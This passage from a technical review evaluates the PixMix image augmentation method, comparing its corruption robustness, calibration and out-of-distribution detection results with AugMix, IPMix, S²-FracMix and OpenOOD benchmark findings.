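On ImageNet-R, PixMix lowers error from 63.8% to 60.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that Stylized ImageNet does better, at 58.5%, but point out that its training suits this test and lowers accuracy on clean photographs. Noise2Net's result is harder to discount, because its error on ImageNet-R is 57.6% and its clean error is only 0.1 points higher than PixMix's.

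Gains are smaller on ordinary photographs from new sources. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, PixMix raised accuracy from 63.3% to 65.8% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of the original test set, and from 17.3% to 18.5% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. It also raised accuracy on the original test set by 1.5 points, so it had little or no additional benefit on these photographs. On ImageNet-A, the photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 5.9%, but CutMix reached 7.2%.

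### Consistency and AugMix's missing penalty

PixMix lowers the ImageNet flip rate from 58.0 to 51.1, and AugMix lowers it to 52.7. This AugMix lacks its usual penalty for inconsistent predictions, which at least triples the memory needed per batch. In its full form, AugMix shows the network the original photograph and two altered versions. The network gives each a probability distribution over the classes: *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Training then minimizes

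$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_i\,\Big\|\,\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss for the correct class *y*. The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far the three distributions are from their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and λ sets its weight.

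Hendrycks and colleagues reported in the AugMix paper that full AugMix, which includes the term, cut the flip rate on ImageNet from 57.2 to 37.4, far below PixMix's 51.1. Full AugMix is therefore the better choice for consistency if enough memory is available. The term's effect on corruption robustness is less clear. Full AugMix lowered the CIFAR-100 error of a narrower Wide ResNet by 17.4 points, from 53.3% to 35.9%. On the network used for PixMix, the reduced version lowered error by 14.6 points and PixMix by 19.5, so PixMix probably still leads full AugMix, but by a smaller margin. The PixMix paper does not test PixMix with the term added.

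Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that, without the two noise perturbations, PixMix has the most stable predictions of all the methods they considered. Their breakdown by perturbation omits PixMix, but the claim conflicts with their other figures. EDSR's flip rate averages 46.9 over the eight remaining perturbations. PixMix's overall flip rate is 51.1, so it could beat EDSR there only if it averaged more than 68 on the two noise perturbations. The baseline averages 58.5 on those two, and it would be strange for PixMix to be less stable than the baseline on noise, where it improves accuracy most.

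### Adversarial attacks

The attack on the CIFAR networks takes 20 steps and may change each pixel value by at most two brightness levels out of 255. This is a weak attack. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed changes four times as large when they trained an adversarially robust network for comparison.

PixMix raises accuracy on attacked images from the baseline's 3.2% to 7.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 8.7% to 17.9% on CIFAR-10. It beats the other augmentations on both datasets, but the classifier still fails too often to be relied on.

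The choice of network can affect error under attack more than PixMix's improvement of 3.9 points. Under the same attack, Huang and colleagues' successor method had CIFAR-100 errors of 89.4% on a Wide ResNet 40-4 and 96.9% on a ResNeXt-29, a difference of 7.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues tested attacks on only one kind of CIFAR network, so it is unclear whether PixMix's gain would carry over to others.

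Hendrycks and colleagues omit adversarial attacks from their ImageNet tables because accuracy fell to zero for every method they tested. They write that PixMix outperforms the ImageNet baseline on all safety measures, but their ImageNet results support this for only four of the five.

### Later methods that mix in fractals

Huang and colleagues' IPMix runs a photograph through three separate chains, as AugMix does. Some chains apply ordinary alterations and others blend in fractals. The program then averages the chains and blends the result with the original photograph. IPMix does better than PixMix on most of their tests:

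| Measure | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 clean error | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 mCE | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| ImageNet clean error | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet mCE | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet-R error | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet mFR | 50.8 | 48.5 |
| ImageNet-C̄ error | 47.1 | 47.9 |

Most of IPMix's advantage over PixMix in mCE on CIFAR-100 seems to come from how it blends pixels. When Huang and colleagues restricted IPMix to addition and multiplication, the two operations in PixMix, its mCE was 31.0, practically the same as PixMix's. When they used only random pixel mixing, which takes each pixel from one picture or the other according to a random mask, it was 28.7.

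Random pixel mixing produces speckled images that look similar to impulse noise, one of the test corruptions, in which random pixels turn black or white. This may be why IPMix's lead shrinks on the newer corruptions, from 2.5 points to 0.7 on CIFAR-100, and disappears on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues write that their ordinary alterations do not overlap with ImageNet-C, but one of their examples, brightness, is in ImageNet-C.

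Other researchers have changed where the fractals go. DiffuseMix (2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to augment photographs and spreads fractal texture across the whole image. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, argued that covering the whole image damages its content, so they put fractals only in salient regions, the parts that stand out from their surroundings. Their program selects patches half and a quarter of the image's width and keeps those with enough salient area. It blends each patch with 20% fractal, rotates the salient parts and blurs the rest. Finally, it enlarges the *n* patches to full size, giving images *R*₁ to *Rₙ*, and averages them into the photograph *I* with a random weight α:

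$$\tilde I=\alpha I+\frac{1-\alpha}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}R_k$$

Because of the enlargement, the fractal texture ends up across the background after all.

Islam and colleagues report an mCE of 27.8, a flip rate of 4.8 and an error under attack of 89.2, compared with 30.5, 5.7 and 92.9 for PixMix. This comparison is open to doubt. The scores for PixMix and the other rivals are identical to those in PixMix's own CIFAR-100 table, so they evidently come from there and not from new runs. Islam and colleagues also claim a 2.8-point lead in clean error, with 19.8% against 22.6% for PixMix, but 22.6% is PixMix's error on ImageNet. Their own ResNet-50 has an ImageNet error of about 21.5%, so the 19.8% must be for CIFAR-100, where PixMix has 20.3% and the lead is only half a point.

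A larger problem is that the 27.8% corruption error is far below what Islam and colleagues report in another table. There, S²-FracMix with a ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 53.84% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which is an error of about 46%. A different network is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap, since PixMix's mCE varied by only about three points across Huang and colleagues' four networks. Until someone reproduces the lower figure, it is poor evidence that S²-FracMix improves on PixMix.

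Islam and colleagues' tests on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, are more informative about the design. Limiting fractals to salient patches gave 92.78% accuracy, compared with 92.27% for fractals across the whole image, so placement mattered little. They also found that a few hundred fractals are enough, since accuracy was 90.54% with 100 fractals and 90.56% with 400 or 500, a difference of about two test images. This suggests that PixMix might need far fewer than the 14,230 fractals it uses, but the test measured only clean accuracy.

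### Corruption robustness since PixMix

The best recent results on small images come from other kinds of training data. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) replaced about half of each epoch's photographs with images from a diffusion model and repainted some pictures in the styles of paintings. They also used TrivialAugment, which applies one random alteration to an image. The repainting made the synthetic images less realistic by a standard measure but more useful for training, perhaps because it replaced their slightly wrong textures and left the shapes intact.

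After 600 epochs, and with some further augmentations, their network classified 74.9% of corrupted CIFAR-100 images correctly. NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 72.8% with equally long training. Siedel and colleagues did not test PixMix, but its published mCE of 30.5 corresponds to 69.5% accuracy. The gap was smaller on the newer corruptions, where their network reached 64.3% and PixMix's published accuracy is 63.3%. The comparison is rough because the networks and training lengths differ, but PixMix remains competitive on those corruptions with a sixth of the epochs and no image generator. Their repainting also makes each epoch take more than twice as long as in ordinary training.

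On ImageNet, better general training has largely caught up with PixMix. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained for 600 epochs using TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and other standard techniques. This modern recipe lowered mCE from 76.7 to 66.5, close to PixMix's 65.8, and clean error from 24.3% to 19.3%, well below PixMix's 22.6%.

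Yang and colleagues then added their own method, which finds the filters in the network's first layers that react least to corruption, keeps them, and replaces the others with flipped or shuffled copies. This lowered mCE to 61.5 but raised clean error to 20.5%. Changing the network had a larger effect. ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger design, had an mCE of 53.6 with the modern recipe alone. That is 12.9 points below the ResNet-50 with the same recipe, a slightly larger difference than PixMix's 12.4-point gain over its baseline.

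## Effects on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar images

### Calibration

PixMix's largest and most consistent gains are in calibration. On corrupted images, it lowers the RMS calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 22.7% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10, from 31.2% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 12.0% to 6.3% on ImageNet. As the corruption of ImageNet images gets more severe, calibration error rises much more slowly with PixMix than with the baseline.

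| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.4 | 22.7 | 14.6 | 31.2 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Cutout | 3.3 | 17.8 | 11.4 | 31.1 | 3.8 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixup | 12.5 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| AutoAugment | 4.0 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
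| AugMix | 5.1 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| PixMix | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

PixMix has the lowest calibration error in every column, though AutoAugment ties with it on clean ImageNet images. Its lead is small on ImageNet-C, where Stylized ImageNet is 0.2 points behind at 6.5, and much larger on ImageNet-C̄, where the next-best method has more than twice its error. The corruptions in ImageNet-C̄ include the wave patterns that resemble PixMix's training images. Two adversarially trained networks are slightly better calibrated on artistic renditions, at 10.2 and 10.7, but they misclassify far more clean photographs.

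The baseline may have had less training than PixMix, which could explain some of PixMix's gain on ImageNet. Cutout achieves nine tenths of PixMix's gain on clean ImageNet images and more than half of its gain on renditions, but it lowers the error on ImageNet-C, which measures robustness to corruption, by less than a point.

Better accuracy explains another part of the improvement in calibration. If a network stays as confident as before but gets more images right, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks, and PixMix raises accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 19.5 points. But accuracy can't explain all of the improvement, because on clean CIFAR-100 images PixMix lowers the classification error by only one point and still halves the calibration error. A likely reason is that the mixed images are hard to classify. A network that gets every training image right can keep lowering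 its loss by becoming more confident, but overconfidence raises the loss if the network still misclassifies photographs half covered by fractals.

The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out images. It needs no retraining, and anyone could apply it to the baseline or to a network trained with PixMix.

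A later measurement supports the result on clean ImageNet images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, list the expected calibration error (ECE) of many trained networks. With *N* images in all and *n*ᵦ of them in confidence bin *b*, this is the average gap

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

RMS calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE was 3.62% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.49% for one trained with PixMix for 90 epochs. The PixMix network's accuracy, 77.43%, matches the figure in the PixMix paper, so it is probably the same trained network, measured again by other people. A network trained with PixMix for 180 epochs was more accurate, at 78.18%, but less well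 calibrated, with an ECE of 2.19%.

### Robust methods with poor calibration

Gains in corruption robustness do not always bring better calibration. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested NoisyMix, a method from the Mixup family that blends the network's internal features as well as images and adds noise. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, NoisyMix raised accuracy from 49.4% to 71.6% but lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 27.0% to 21.9%. On CIFAR-10 it made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 17.6% to 20.8% on corrupted images and from 3.3% to 20.2% on clean ones.

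The clean CIFAR-10 result must come mostly from too little confidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the part of the ECE that comes from overconfidence can't exceed the classification error:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\max(\mathrm{confidence}_b-\mathrm{accuracy}_b,\,0)\;\le\;\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(1-\mathrm{accuracy}_b)=\text{error rate}$$

NoisyMix's error on clean CIFAR-10 images is 4.4%, so at least 15.8 of the 20.2 points are underconfidence. The blended labels in this family of methods are a likely cause. PixMix keeps the photograph's label unchanged, which may be why it avoids the problem.

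Hu and colleagues reduced the trade-off by adding a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which discourages sharp changes in loss near the training images. With the penalty, NoisyMix's ECE fell to 7.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 13.0% on corrupted CIFAR-100, while accuracy changed by at most a quarter of a percentage point. They did not test PixMix, and their ECE figures are not comparable with the RMS errors in the PixMix paper. Their results show that a classifier can be highly robust to corruption but poorly calibrated, so PixMix's gains in robustness did not guarantee its gains in calibration.

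### Anomaly detection in the original paper

PixMix raises the average AUROC from 91.9 to 97.0 on CIFAR-10, from 77.7 to 89.3 on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7 to 85.7 on ImageNet. Outlier Exposure does slightly better on the CIFAR datasets, at 98.4 and 90.3. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test Outlier Exposure on ImageNet. The next-best methods there after PixMix, Stylized ImageNet and Noise2Net, both reach 84.8.

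PixMix improved the detection of unfamiliar images, which its authors found surprising. Outlier Exposure trains the network to be uncertain about pictures from outside its classes. PixMix instead blends such pictures into a training photograph, such as one of a frog, and trains the network to answer "frog". One would expect this to make unfamiliar images look more familiar to the network and so harder to detect.

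PixMix may lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar patterns because it mixes the same fractals into training images of every class. The network would then learn that these patterns don't help predict the class, and assign low confidence to an image that contains only a pattern. If this is right, networks trained with PixMix should be very good at rejecting noise and abstract patterns, but less good at rejecting photographs of unfamiliar things.

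The paper's most detailed results fit that prediction. They come from a ResNet-18 that was first trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs in 365 scene categories, and then trained for ten more epochs with PixMix or Outlier Exposure. Rademacher noise randomly sets each pixel value to one of two extremes. Places69 contains 69 scene categories that are not in Places365.

| Anomalies (AUROC) | Baseline | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
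|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Unseen scenes (Places69) | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average of all seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Average without noise and blobs | 71.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 |

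Over all seven sets, PixMix nearly matches Outlier Exposure, as the authors write, but 84% of its gain over the baseline comes from the sets of noise and blobs. On the four sets of photographs, it improves on the baseline by 6.5 points, about half of Outlier Exposure's 13.3. Neither method helps much with unseen scenes, which are the hardest case and the anomalies most like the training classes. PixMix gains 0.8 points there and Outlier Exposure gains 1.6.

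PixMix does better on unseen scenes under another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends more on whether the images with the highest anomaly scores really are anomalies. On Places69, PixMix raises AUPR from 23.4 to 31.3, while Outlier Exposure reaches 24.9. PixMix also has the higher average AUPR, 76.2 against 66.9, but excluding the noise and blob images, it averages 58.4 and Outlier Exposure averages 67.6.

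The CIFAR and ImageNet averages also include the three artificial sets, and the paper doesn't break these averages down by set. A 14-point gain on each artificial set would produce the whole six-point increase on ImageNet, even with no improvement on photographs.

### Results on the OpenOOD benchmarks

Later benchmarks removed the noise and blobs and separated easy anomalies from hard ones. In *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang, Wang and colleagues, including Hendrycks, compared 35 methods under common training settings. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images (anomalies resembling the training classes) came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The far-OOD images were handwritten digits, clothing, textures and scenes.

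PixMix had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 93.1. An ordinary network scored 86.9 with the simplest detector, which uses the network's confidence in its top prediction. On CIFAR-100, PixMix raised far-OOD AUROC from 77.6 to 85.5, but its near-OOD score of 79.6 was slightly below the ordinary network's 80.1. Each method had only one training run, so the half-point difference on CIFAR-100 means little, though the 6.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 is less likely to be due to chance.

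This benchmark is a poor test of PixMix against Outlier Exposure, which scored only 76.4 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as the known anomalies for Outlier Exposure, including some images from classes the network was supposed to recognize, so the training made the network less certain about those classes.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They kept the classes in the training, validation and test anomalies separate, and ran each method three times except on the full ImageNet. With suitable training anomalies, Outlier Exposure reached 94.8 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 88.3 for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to its training anomalies closely resembling one of the test sets.

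The tests of PixMix used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset. The anomalies were all photographs. They included hard-to-distinguish objects for near-OOD (out-of-distribution) detection, and plants, animals and textures for far-OOD detection. The table compares the top-confidence detector with ASH, which removes weak activations late in the network and rescales the rest before computing a score.

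| Detector | Training | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | Baseline | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Top confidence | AugMix | 83.49 | 90.68 | 77.49 | 86.67 |
| Top confidence | PixMix | 82.15 | 90.23 | 76.86 | 85.63 |
| ASH | Baseline | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ASH | AugMix | 82.87 | 94.66 | 82.16 | 96.05 |
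| ASH | PixMix | 81.36 | 95.01 | 78.92 | 92.17 |

AugMix improves on the baseline in every column with both detectors, but on ImageNet-200 PixMix lowers near-OOD AUROC by about a point with either detector and accuracy from 86.37% to 85.79%. The baseline's scores varied by less than 0.1 between runs with the top-confidence detector, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Short training may be part of the reason, since these networks were trained from scratch for 100 epochs, while the PixMix experiments started from a trained network.

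Outlier Exposure also has mixed results on ImageNet-200. Its near-OOD AUROC of 84.84 is higher than PixMix's, but its far-OOD AUROC of 89.02 is below the baseline's. Zhang and colleagues did not use it on ImageNet-1K because training anomalies that don't overlap with the test anomalies are difficult to find. PixMix has a practical advantage there, since its mixing set doesn't need to be selected to avoid this overlap.

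On ImageNet-1K, PixMix gains less than a point with top confidence, compared with six in the original paper. The network's accuracy, 77.44%, again matches the paper's, so the weights are probably the same and the smaller gain most likely comes from the different anomalies. With ASH, PixMix lowers far-OOD AUROC by 3.6 points. With ReAct, a detector that caps unusually strong activations, it also lowers far-OOD AUROC, from 93.67 to 91.59, but raises near-OOD AUROC from 77.38 to 79.12.

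### Corrupted images of familiar things

Ordinary anomaly tests compare unfamiliar images with clean familiar ones. A detector in use would also receive foggy and blurred pictures of familiar things, and it should not reject a picture of a dog because of fog. Zhang and colleagues tested this with full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted images, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs to the familiar set. This test bears directly on the PixMix claim, because a network needs both robustness and anomaly detection to do well on it.

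The results below are for ImageNet-1K, with near-OOD AUROC before the slash and far-OOD AUROC after it. GradNorm detects unfamiliar images using the size of the network's gradients. SHE compares an image's internal features with stored patterns for each class.

| Training | Accuracy | Top confidence | GradNorm | SHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.35 | 60.79 / 72.32 | 62.70 / 83.49 | 61.21 / 83.04 |
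| AugMix | 57.46 | 63.14 / 74.62 | 67.10 / 81.29 | 69.66 / 83.06 |
| PixMix | 57.27 | 62.51 / 73.47 | 61.07 / 70.00 | 65.02 / 77.03 |

Full-spectrum detection is hard for all three networks. With top confidence as the detection score, the baseline's near-OOD AUROC drops from 76.02 in the ordinary test to 60.79 in the full-spectrum test, because the detector often flags damaged pictures of familiar things as anomalies. PixMix recovers 1.7 points of that drop and AugMix recovers 2.4. With GradNorm, PixMix loses 13.5 points on far-OOD images.

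AugMix beats PixMix in every column, including accuracy, although PixMix was clearly more robust in the original paper. This AugMix network has an error of 22.4% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 22.8% for the one in the PixMix paper. It may be a stronger version that includes the penalty for inconsistent predictions, which the PixMix paper left out.

### The choice of detector

Whether PixMix helps therefore depends heavily on the detector. Krumpl and colleagues found that this is a general problem. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, including two trained with PixMix. The eight sets of anomalies ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial images. Because the networks shared a design and a training dataset, differences between them had to come from how they were trained.

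They used analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of anomaly accounted for 34%. The interaction between training method and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either factor did alone. A detector that works well with one training method may therefore work badly with another, so neither detectors nor training methods have a fixed ranking. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which all detectors perform poorly, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

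Their explanation is that researchers develop many detectors on ordinarily trained networks and fit them to those networks' characteristics. ReAct and ASH, for example, rely on particular patterns of strong and weak activations, which a new training method can change. Both perform at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50. Detectors based on distances between features, or on statistics from many layers, depend less on the strength of individual activations and lose only about two points on average when the training changes.

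This would explain why PixMix can slightly improve the top-confidence detector on ImageNet-1K and harm ASH on the same network. However, Krumpl and colleagues examined the features closely only for Mixup, CutMix and a modern training recipe, so applying the explanation to PixMix is an inference. The effect also varies between networks, since PixMix with ASH has the best far-OOD result of all the augmentations on ImageNet-200.

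The study also suggests why a more accurate network can score higher on anomaly detection without being any better at recognizing unfamiliar images. Averaged over the 56 networks, the top-confidence detector separated anomalies from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 90.7, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7. It tends to mistake misclassified images for anomalies, so a network that misclassifies fewer images scores higher. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7 in both cases. Testing PixMix with such a detector would help separate a real gain in anomaly detection from a side effect of better accuracy.
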